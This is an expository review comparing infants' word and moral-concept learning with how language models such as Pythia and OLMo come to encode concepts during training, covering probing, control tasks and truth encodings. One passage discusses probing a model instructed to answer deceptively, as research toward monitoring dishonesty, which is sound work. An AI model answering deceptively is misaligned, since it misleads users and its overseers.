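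Crosscoders have trouble representing a change of meaning, which is their most serious limit for a comparison with children. A crosscoder treats a feature as the same when it is active on the same tokens, but a child's "dog" may cover squirrels one month and exclude them a few months later. Ge and colleagues' version allows some change, but a feature is active on fewer tokens where its norm is smaller, so a concept that starts weak will also look narrow at first, even if the model applied it too broadly. Minder and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different places.

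## When a concept can be read, and when the model uses it

The point in training at which a model acquires a concept can depend on whether one measures its activations or its output, as He and colleagues showed with a probe for singular and plural subjects. The age at which a child learns a word can likewise depend on whether one measures comprehension or speech, because children understand many words months before they say them.

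### Looking at the banana

Most children say their first words at around 12 months. *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns* (Bergelson and Swingley, 2012) tested whether infants understand any words before then. Each of 33 infants sat on a parent's lap in front of two pictures, one of a food and one of a body part, such as a banana and hair. The parent heard a sentence over headphones, such as "Look at the banana", and repeated it aloud while an eye tracker recorded where the infant looked.

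Infants prefer some pictures regardless of what they hear, so Bergelson and Swingley compared how long infants looked at the same picture after different words. An infant who looked at the banana 54% of the time after hearing "banana", and 47% after hearing "hair", would score 0.07. The average score was 0.074, and 26 of the 33 infants scored above zero. The six- and seven-month-olds averaged 0.058 and the eight- and nine-month-olds 0.082.

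In a harder test, the infants saw one scene with several foods or body parts. Their looking at an item rose by about 4 percentage points after the parent named it. That suggests some infants could tell a banana from other foods, but when Bergelson and Swingley averaged by word instead of by infant, the result fell just short of statistical significance.

In *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?* (Kartushina and Mayor, 2019), no parent reported that their child said any of the words tested. On the CDI, parents most often answered that their child understood none of its 395 words. The paper reports that children first say "spoon" at 16.4 months and "hand" at 18.1 months, and both words were in the experiment. Taken at face value, the gap between understanding and saying "spoon" is at least seven months. But each infant heard each word only three times, which is too few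 to show which words any one infant knew.

### Whether six-month-olds know the meaning

Kartushina and Mayor tried to repeat the result with 50 Norwegian infants of the same ages. They found no sign that the infants understood the words in their planned analysis, but they found some evidence of understanding at eight to nine months in an exploratory analysis.

They propose another explanation for the original result. Parents say "hair" about four times as often as "banana", so an infant might look at the more familiar object on hearing the more familiar word, without knowing what the word means. In the 2012 data, pairs with a larger difference in frequency produced larger effects ($r = 0.71$), but there were only eight pairs.

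To test this, Kartushina and Mayor added trials in which the spoken word named neither picture. The word matched one picture only in how common it was, or only in where children usually hear it, as "spoon" and "cookie" are both heard in the kitchen. Neither cue alone was enough for the eight- and nine-month-olds. Kartushina and Mayor conclude that infants of this age have weak links between words and objects, and need a cue such as a difference in frequency to show those links.

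In *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations in German-Learning 6- to 14-Month-Olds*, Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021) tested 42 infants and also found no overall effect. Again the infants did better when one word in the pair was more common. Both studies used a stranger's voice, whereas Bergelson and Swingley used the parent's. This difference may matter, since Steil and colleagues describe a study of brain activity in which nine-month-old Hungarian infants understood nouns from a familiar speaker but not from an unfamiliar one.

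Other studies support the claim that infants understand words early. Bergelson and Swingley (2015) replicated their finding in *Early word comprehension in infants*, using new words and video clips with 49 infants aged 6 to 16 months. In *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, naming a picture raised the odds that an infant would look at it by 28%, which would raise a 50% chance to 56%. The effect size was 1.05 standard deviations, and the increase was larger in older infants.

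Kartushina and Mayor planned for an effect size of 0.41, taken from earlier work. With 50 infants, a study would miss a real effect of that size one time in five, so a single failure to find it is weak evidence against it. There is good evidence that infants have some understanding of words before their first birthday, but the evidence at six months is less secure and seems to depend on the speaker, the language and the pair of pictures.

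### Recognition after the first sign of it

The infants in Bergelson and Swingley's first study did not get noticeably better between 6 and 13 months, but improved sharply at about 14 months. The 2015 study found the same. The older infants could have improved without understanding a word like "banana" any better. Bergelson and Swingley suggest that they may understand the whole sentence better, or may have realized that the experiment is a game of finding things.

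Children's word meanings become more precise with age, though. Kartushina and Mayor cite a study in which 12-month-olds looked at a cookie just as much after hearing "banana" as after hearing "cookie", when no banana was present. By 18 months, children looked more after hearing the right word.

The largest study of later improvement is Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*. They combined 26 sets of data on 2,555 English-speaking children aged six months to six years, all tested with two pictures and a spoken name. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of age. Reaction time, which they measured only when a child happened to be looking at the wrong picture, followed a power law:

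$$\log(\text{reaction time}) = a - b \log(\text{age})$$

On such a curve, reaction time falls by the same proportion between the ages of one and two as between two and four. Children also became more consistent from one trial to the next. Frank and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that recognising words is a skill that improves with practice, rather than something a child either has or lacks.

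Allowing for age, children with larger vocabularies recognised words faster and more accurately (correlations of −0.35 with recognition time and 0.45 with accuracy). Children who were faster at the start of a study also gained words faster during it. But children whose recognition sped up more gained words no faster than others, so these data don't support the idea that faster recognition and vocabulary growth reinforce each other. Frank and colleagues warn that most children had too few repeat tests to settle the question.

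The choice of test affects what researchers find, even in the same children. Gerbrand, Wengman and Forssman (2025), in *Gazing Into Language Development*, followed 70 Swedish children from 10 to 24 months of age. Scores on the two-picture test were stable over time and correlated with later vocabulary. A second test measured whether a child's pupils widened when a picture didn't match the word before it. Those scores were not stable, and some of their correlations with vocabulary were in unexpected directions.

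### Probes that memorise words

A probe can succeed for the wrong reason, as an infant might by matching common words with familiar objects. A probe can identify individual words from the activations of even an untrained network, so with enough capacity it can memorise a label for each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from such memorisation.

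Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and kept it wherever the word occurred. If "dog" drew label 7, it was always 7. Nothing in the language could have taught the model these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its label. The probe's selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

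$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could have memorised nearly everything. Low selectivity leaves open what the probe was using, but as Barez and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the model lacks the property.

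Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The same could happen between two checkpoints. If individual words become harder to identify from the activations during training, a probe's accuracy might stay flat while the model is learning the concept.

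### Information that the model leaves unused

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model had to pick the right value from several competing ones and chose wrongly. In one such setting, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer from the model's activations 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

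Researchers can check whether a model relies on information by removing it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B, an assistant model they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. The two lists of the top 200 shared only 22 features, though chance would have given two or three.

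Removing features that appeared on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The removals did not make the model honest. In one test on 800 statements, they changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True".

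The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12% for shared features and 9% for features that mattered only to the probe. But the overlap between the lists is small, so a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features drive the model's answers.

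A model can also use information that a probe has trouble reading. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the count, but a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count easily from the same positions, but changing those activations had little effect. By then the model had apparently copied the relevant information to the position that produces the answer.

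### How Concept Energy works

Removing a concept at every checkpoint takes a lot of work, and the result depends on how well the removal was done. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) instead propose Concept Energy, which measures how sensitive the model's prediction error is to changes along the directions that encode a concept.

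The calculation starts by training a separate linear probe at each layer and checkpoint. A yes-or-no probe gives a single direction. A probe for $C$ categories has one list of weights per category, and subtracting their average leaves $C-1$ independent directions. These directions span the concept subspace, which the columns of a matrix $U$ describe using perpendicular directions of length 1.

Next comes the sensitivity of the error. At each position in a text, the gradient $g$ is a list of how quickly the next-token error would change if each number in the activation changed slightly. Wang and colleagues multiply each gradient by itself to form a table, $g g^T$, and average the tables over $N$ positions:

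$$G = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^T$$

This is the average gradient outer product. Averaging the gradients themselves would not work, because the gradient for one text may point toward more of a concept and the gradient for another toward less, and the two would cancel out.

The share of this sensitivity that falls in the concept subspace is

$$\pi = \frac{\text{tr}(U^T G U)}{\text{tr}(G)}$$

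where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal. A subspace with more directions will capture a larger share whatever it represents. On average, a random subspace with $k$ of the activation's $d$ dimensions captures $k/d$. Wang and colleagues divide by this and take the logarithm:

$$\text{OE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}$$

They call the result optimization engagement. A value of 0 means the concept's directions matter no more to the error than random ones, and each additional unit means they matter twice as much.

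The last step deals with memorisation. They train a second probe on a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, calculate the same quantity for its subspace, and subtract it:

$$\text{Concept Energy} = \text{OE}_{\text{real}} - \text{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

In a small example, activations have four numbers, and the gradients at two positions are $g_1 = (2, 1, 1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1, 1, 2)$. The real probe's direction is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and the control probe's is $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. The diagonal of $G$ is $(4, 1, 1, 2)$, so the trace is 8. Averaging the gradients along the real probe's direction would give zero, since 2 and −2 cancel, but the sensitivity computed from $G$ is 4.

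| | Share of sensitivity | Expected for a random direction | OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real probe | 4/8 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Control probe | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.25 | −1 |

The Concept Energy is $1 - (-1) = 2$, so the concept's direction captures four times as much of the sensitivity as the control's. When both subspaces have the same number of dimensions, as here, the random baseline cancels out of the Concept Energy, but it is still needed to interpret each OE value separately. In Pythia-410M, whose activations have 1,024 numbers, 15 random directions would capture about 1.5% of the sensitivity.

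High Concept Energy doesn't mean the model uses the concept, and Wang and colleagues warn against citing it that way. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in an activation. It doesn't show what would happen if the concept were missing, or how training changed the weights.

### Twelve concepts at 19 checkpoints

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 checkpoints, from step 1 to step 143,000. Some of these are concepts only in a loose sense. Five are statistics, such as how common a token is or how strongly two tokens go together. Four are grammatical, including part of speech. The three closest to word meaning are types of named entity (person, organisation or place), types of noun and types of verb.

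Concept Energy was close to zero during the first 32 steps. In Pythia-1B, 59% of the measurements were positive during those steps, compared with 90% from step 64 onwards. Concept Energy for the grammatical and meaning-related concepts mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before or after the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity. They treated the two as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. Part of speech was an exception in both models.

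The order depends on which point of the energy curve one chooses:

| Point on the Concept Energy curve | Before / with / after the rise in readability, Pythia-410M | The same, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

Choosing the first peak favours an early date, because later peaks are ignored even if they are larger. If sensitivity is dated by the halfway point of the total energy instead, it has hardly any lead over readability. So the results support the claim that the error becomes sensitive to a concept early, often before the concept becomes much easier to read, but they don't show that most of this sensitivity develops before then.

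About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. In the third layer of Pythia-1B, the energy for token frequency peaked early, fell, then rose again and ended high. Probe scores usually rise and then level off, so a researcher who looked only at those scores would conclude that learning had finished. Wang and colleagues suggest that some concepts may need continual reinforcement, or that the model may learn them at several points in training.

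They also compared the measures with behaviour. For subject-verb agreement in Pythia-410M, readability rose fastest at about step 297 and Concept Energy first peaked at about step 357, close enough to count as simultaneous. The model's preference for grammatical sentences grew fastest at about step 1,414. That figure is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the fastest growth could have occurred anywhere between them.

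The date from the probe is also uncertain. The probe had to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and it reached 93% accuracy after about 1,000 training steps. But a method that looked only at the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, so some of the probe's early rise may come from that word rather than from knowledge of the subject. The probe and the behavioural test also used different sentences. Still, the order of the two agrees with He and colleagues' result in a larger Pythia model.

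Information can also stay readable in a model's activations after its predictions have stopped matching that information closely. Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to plain token frequencies at step 256, and Pythia-1B's at step 128. Both models' predictions then moved away from these frequencies as the models learned to use context, but a probe could still read each token's frequency from the activations.

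### How little of an activation the output needs

*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) examines more directly when a model uses a concept, by changing the activations and running the rest of the model. The study covers seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B, at eight checkpoints and six layers each.

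They first split the activations into components, using singular value decomposition and three related methods. Each component $i$ then gets a dial $z_i$ between 0, which removes it, and 1, which keeps it in full. An optimiser sets the dials to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the reduced activation does at some target, and $\lambda$ penalises keeping components. Finally, Bernas and colleagues put the reduced activation back into the model and test it on new text. If the target survives, the components that remain are functionally sufficient for it.

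They compared several targets. The first was to rebuild the activation itself. Another was to preserve what a simple added translator could pass from that layer to the model's output layer, which is close to what a probe could read. A third was to preserve the model's actual predictions.

| Target | Share of the components' total weight kept | Change in predictions, relative to the original error | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Error in rebuilding the activation |
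|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 73.0% | 0.9% | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| Preserve what the translator can read | 83.4% | 1.4% | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| Preserve the predictions | 6.6% | 2.0% | 0.80 | 0.959 |

These are medians across the seven models. In the last column, replacing every activation with the average activation would score 1. The components that kept the model's output nearly unchanged therefore gave an activation that barely resembled the original.

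This is possible because the later layers respond strongly to some directions and weakly to others. For small changes, Bernas and colleagues show that the change in predictions is approximately

$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2} \bar{\lambda} R$$

Here $R$ is the squared error in the activation, and $\bar{\lambda}$, which is different from the penalty $\lambda$, is how sensitive the predictions are to an error in that direction. A squared error of 10 with a sensitivity of 0.01 gives $Q = 0.05$, while a squared error of 1 with a sensitivity of 1 gives $Q = 0.5$. The second squared error is one tenth as large but damages the predictions ten times as much.

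The 6.6% figure does not mean that a model uses 6.6% of its concepts, because the components have no names and need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Bernas and colleagues also used the same penalty for every target, although the losses have different scales, so the penalty may affect some targets more than others. Using the smaller selection slightly reduces accuracy. Because a model can store the same information in several places, a set of components may be sufficient without being the one the model normally uses.

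Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that, despite its title, their study doesn't show when any particular concept emerges. In the Pythia models and OLMo, the reduced activations changed the predictions more at later checkpoints, but in EuroBERT-210M, a model that fills in hidden words, they had less effect at later checkpoints. To find out when a model starts using a concept such as "animal" or "harm", researchers would have to run a similar test on that concept at every checkpoint, along with a test that removes the concept.

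### Whether this is comprehension before production

Children seem to understand words before they say them, and probes seem to detect concepts in a language model before the model uses them in its output, but the two delays have different causes.

A seven-month-old who knows what "banana" means still can't say it. The child has to learn to control the tongue and lips, remember the sound of the word and retrieve it at the right moment. Even then, the child may say a more common word instead, as in Ferreira Pinto and Xu's simulation. A language model has nothing to pronounce, and it can output every token in its vocabulary from the first step of training. If a probe can read grammatical number while the model still chooses verb forms at random, a likely reason is that the later layers have not yet learned to use the information. We could check this by freezing the layers up to the probe and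 training only the later ones. If the model then quickly got better at choosing verb forms, the earlier layers already had the information it needed, and the later layers had not learned to use it.

When an infant hears "banana" and looks towards the banana, the infant is already using the word's meaning to guide an action. A probe, by contrast, is a separate classifier that researchers train with labels, and the model itself may not use what the probe finds. Probing is more like analysing infants' brain scans, as O'Doherty and colleagues did when they found categories in two-month-olds.

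Tests of a model's output are a closer match for the two-picture test. In Wang and colleagues' agreement test, the model had to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, which is also a choice between two options. The model's later date, around step 1,414, is therefore comparable to the infant's first looks rather than the child's first words.

A model can show something like a gap between understanding and speech if researchers compare that kind of choice with free writing. If the model always writes its most probable token, as in La Fiandra and colleagues' experiment, it may correctly give "have" a higher probability than "has" and still write "the", because "the" is more probable than either. The delay before "have" appears in the model's writing then comes partly from the rule for choosing tokens, which researchers can change without further training.

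## Moral concepts and truth during pre-training

Developers need to know when a model forms concepts like harm and truth in order to monitor it for harmful or dishonest behaviour. A few studies have followed these concepts through pre-training. As in studies of infants, a test can detect the learner's familiarity with a word before the learner has the concept.

### From "betrayed" to "lied to protect"

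In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. Each probe had to distinguish the two sentences in a minimal pair, which differ as little as possible. The paper defines a concept's onset as the first checkpoint at which the probes' accuracy, averaged across the model's 16 layers, reached 70%.

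| What the pairs test | Example | Onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from counting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | "She betrayed the woman" / "She greeted the woman" | Step 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | "excellent food" / "terrible food" | Step 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on combining words | Lying to parents "to protect" a brother / "to humiliate" him | Step 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
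| Syntax | "She handed the finished report" / "She handed finished the report" | Step 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The last column comes from a classifier that only counts words and doesn't use the language model. In every case, the easier the sentences are to sort by vocabulary, the earlier the probes succeed. For the first two sets, counting words is enough to pass the 70% cutoff. The onset at step 1,000 may therefore show only that the model had begun to group words like "betrayed" together, not that it had a concept of wrongdoing.

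The order of the last two sets is also uncertain. Step 5,000 comes from an average over four random splits of the sentences into training and test data. Two splits reached the cutoff at step 4,000 and two at step 7,000, which is later than the single result for syntax.

In the third set, both sentences in a pair use the same verb, and the words that differ are fairly mild by themselves. A probe could still learn to associate "protect" with the moral sentences, so Reblitz-Richardson tested the probes on kinds of sentence they had not trained on. The 200 pairs come in four kinds, in which the moral difference lies in the motive, the person affected (giving bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger), the consequence, or the roles (accepting a gift to free an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner). A probe trained on three kinds encounters almost none of the same contrasting words when tested on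 the fourth.

In the finished model, probes passed this transfer test 85% of the time, compared with 60% for word counts. The probes' success rate started at 55%, close to chance, and rose to 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% by step 9,000, where it stayed. It crossed 70% at step 3,000, earlier than the onset in the table.

Word counting is a weak baseline because it treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated. A probe that had learned which words are pleasant could transfer from one to the other without combining their meanings. But it would tend to get "hungry" and "wealthy" backwards, and transfer was at least 80% for all four kinds of sentence. A stricter test would use the same words in the moral and immoral sentences, such as giving bread to the hungry and taking bread from them.

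### How much noise a probe can withstand

The accuracy for morally loaded words reached 94% by step 4,000 and hardly changed after that. It therefore can't show whether the model went on refining the concept. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a second measure, fragility, which depends on how much random noise it takes to make a trained probe fail. At layer $\ell$, the critical noise is

$$\sigma_\ell^* = \min\{\sigma \in S : A(f_\ell,\, h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

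Here $A$ is the accuracy of the probe $f_\ell$ after noise $\varepsilon$ of size $\sigma$ is added to every number in the activation $h_\ell$. $S$ lists the noise levels 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. A low critical noise means the encoding is fragile.

The "animal" probe with weights $(2, 1, -1)$ gave "robin" a score of 0.7. Noise of size $\sigma$ shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{6}$, or about $2.4\sigma$. The score stays positive 61% of the time with $\sigma = 1$ and 54% with $\sigma = 3$. If every test word were like "robin", the critical noise would be 3.

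Suppose another layer encodes the same information in numbers ten times as large. The score is then 7, and the critical noise is ten times as high, at 30. The second layer looks more robust, although it doesn't separate animals from other things any better.

This confound explained most of the results. In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of an activation grows about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. At step 36,000, the late layers seemed seven times as robust as the early ones, but only about twice as robust after Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations at every layer to the same typical size.

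Rescaling also removed the decline during training. The average critical noise had fallen from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, as if the concept were becoming more fragile. After rescaling, it went from 13.8 to 15.0. The size of the activations must therefore have changed during training, so comparisons between checkpoints need rescaling even within one layer. Reblitz-Richardson, however, recommends rescaling for comparisons between layers and considers the raw measure safe across checkpoints within one layer.

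In a fine-tuning experiment, fragility did differ between models with nearly the same probe accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson took copies of the model at step 1,000 and trained them on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on writing by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% or 75% in all three. After adjusting for scale, the critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The difference between the repeated statements and the fables was 0.44, with a 95% interval that barely excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91).

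Probes' accuracy on morally loaded words and their resistance to noise both seem to settle within the first few thousand training steps. This doesn't show that the concept itself is stable, because each checkpoint had its own newly trained probes, which can succeed even if the concept's direction in the model has moved.

### Six kinds of morality

A model could detect moral language without distinguishing cruelty from cheating. Moral Foundations Theory, an influential account in psychology, divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of these six foundations and compared the probes' directions.

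The six directions would have cosine similarities close to 1 if the model had only a general sense that something is moral, and close to 0 if they had nothing in common. In the middle of the finished OLMo-2 1B, their average similarity was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. The average for six non-moral concepts, including tense, sentiment and topic, was 0.013.

The measured similarity between concepts depends strongly on the choice of comparison sentences. Every sentence in the moral set and the non-moral control had its own neutral counterpart. When Reblitz-Richardson instead compared the non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, their average similarity rose to 0.53, because all the probes were partly detecting the difference from the same neutral text.

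The gap between 0.26 and 0.013 shows that the moral directions have something in common, but it may not be morality. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not control for emotion. In addition, the six moral concepts all belong to one subject, while tense and topic do not. A fairer comparison would use six concepts from another single subject, such as emotions or foods.

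The shared component formed early. The average similarity was 0.06 before training, 0.18 at step 1,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. This resembles the move from broad to fine distinctions, with a general moral category forming first and its parts becoming less similar later. However, some of the early rise may reflect improving probes, because inaccurate probes have noisy directions and noise pushes similarities towards zero. The later fall is small, but noise is less likely to explain it because the probes were already accurate by then.

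Moral psychology also predicts that the foundations divide into two sets. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this division, but the test could hardly have detected it. Six foundations can be split into two sets of three in only ten ways, so the p-value would be 0.10 even if the predicted division fit best. The actual p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The most common pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different sets in the predicted division.

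Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied a wider range of models: seven base models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and the post-trained version of each. They estimated directions for five foundations (leaving out liberty) by comparing short moral scenarios with breaches of social convention, then tested them on human-labelled Reddit posts.

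All five directions separated the posts in all seven base models, so pre-training is enough to produce them. But the separation was modest. At the best layer of the typical base model, a post about authority scored higher than a comparison post about 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty did so about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Post-training strengthened some directions and weakened others, depending on the model family.

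The predicted grouping did not appear in these models either. In 12 of the 14, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 and were also the most similar pair in the middle of OLMo-2 1B. The two studies' results differ for care and sanctity, which Yu and colleagues found to be separate from each other and from the rest. Differences in the comparison sentences could explain this, since the choice of sentences strongly affected the similarities in OLMo-2.

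Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect behaviour. In nearly every case, adding a foundation's direction to the activations raised the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. The directions therefore affect behaviour to some degree in finished models. None of these studies ran the same test with suitable controls at a series of checkpoints, so the dates from early training show only when the concepts could be read from the activations, not when they began to affect behaviour.

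### Children's first moral words

Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, looked for the same foundations in about a million utterances by English-speaking children aged one to six and their caretakers. They searched for around 2,000 moral words from a dictionary, then used human judgments and automatic sorting to remove non-moral uses, such as "fair" in "science fair". Words for care and fairness tended to appear earlier and more often than words for authority, loyalty and purity (also called sanctity). Words for care and harm were by far the most common.

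Children therefore learn the words in an order that follows the division missing from the models' directions. These findings are compatible because children could learn one group of words first without treating the words in it as similar. OLMo-2 has no reliable order to compare with the children's. By step 3,000, probes for all six foundations had reached 100% accuracy at their best layer. At step 1,000, accuracy was 100% for authority and 87.5% for care, but each was tested on 16 sentences, so the difference is only two sentences.

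A moral word in a child's speech is weak evidence of a moral concept. Ramezani and colleagues count "help Carrie wash dish" as an expression of care, and much of the talk about purity concerns dirt. A child can also use "good" with no moral meaning, for example to describe soup.

Other evidence suggests that some moral preferences come before any of these words. According to studies that Ramezani and colleagues review, infants of five or six months prefer characters who help others to those who hinder them, and infants of about 15 months expect people to divide things equally. Psychologists disagree about whether these preferences reflect an innate moral sense or whether children build moral concepts later from social experience. In either case, infants respond to how one individual treats another, while the earliest moral onset in OLMo-2 can come from vocabulary alone.

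### How a model could learn to tell true from false

Why a language model would represent truth is less obvious, because training rewards it for predicting text, accurate or not. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can predict the next claim better if it gives false statements a higher probability.

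Their evidence from real text is thin. In a collection of news articles, 2.1% of the events were labeled "certainly false", and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label means only that the event did not happen according to the text. If an article accurately reports that a meeting did not take place, the meeting is labeled false, so the clustering may have little to do with unreliable writers.

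To study the idea in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues trained very small transformers on sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. "France, Paris, Italy, Rome" would be a true sequence. With probability $\rho$, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that has memorised the correct pairs can use the first attribute to judge whether the second will be correct. With many possible attributes, the most this can save is the entropy of $\rho$:

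$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

Encoding truth saves 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. It therefore helps little when nearly all the training text is accurate, and the encoding did appear later when the text was more accurate.

In the main experiment, 99% of the sequences were true. The model memorised the pairs within the first 1,000 batches and then predicted the correct second attribute whether or not the first was correct. A probe could not tell true sequences from false ones until around 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to the correct second attribute when the first was incorrect. When every sequence was true, the model did not develop a truth encoding.

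The mechanism relies on cancellation. Write $e$ for the components that identify a token and $u$ for those that raise its probability as the next token. In a simplified version of the model, and with equal weights for terms of the same type, the first subject $x$ and its attribute $y$ together contribute

$$\zeta = \alpha\,(e_s - e_x) + \beta\,(u_c - u_y)$$

Here $s$ is the subject to which $y$ belongs, $c$ is the correct attribute for $x$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. For "France, Paris", the first bracket is France minus France and the second is Paris minus Paris, so both are zero. For "France, Rome", they are Italy minus France and Paris minus Rome, and neither is zero.

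A false sequence therefore produces a longer activation. The next step, layer normalisation, divides each activation by its length. Suppose the activation for a true sequence has a squared length of 2, including a component of length 1 that is the same in every sequence. If the four leftover terms in a false sequence add 1 to the squared length, normalisation divides by $\sqrt{3}$ instead of $\sqrt{2}$. The constant component then becomes 0.58 in a false sequence and 0.71 in a true one, so a linear probe can separate the two using that component alone.

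Normalisation also makes the model more confident after a true statement, because dividing by a smaller number leaves larger scores for the next token. In the small trained models, probes performed at chance before normalisation and succeeded after it, as this account predicts.

### What carries over to ordinary text

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers on simple factual sentences, again pairing true with true and false with false. The models memorised first and encoded truth later. This shows that the process works in natural language, but because the sentences had the same built-in clustering as the artificial data, the result doesn't show that ordinary text triggers it.

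Llama 3 8B, which had ordinary pre-training, behaves as if false statements tend to appear together. It gave the correct answer to a factual question a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction from false to true tended to raise that probability again.

The best evidence on timing comes from Ravfogel and colleagues, who tested Pythia-6.9B at 15 checkpoints. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the surrounding statements were true. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a true context above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

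| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score for truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two phases are barely visible. By step 10,000, the model had made 63% of its eventual progress on memorising facts, and the probe had made about half of its eventual progress above chance. Both kept improving together, perhaps because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. The score before training was 0.38, although an untrained model should score about 0.5, which suggests that the scores are imprecise.

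Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. Their mechanism therefore shows one way truth could become readable, but large models seem to use another.

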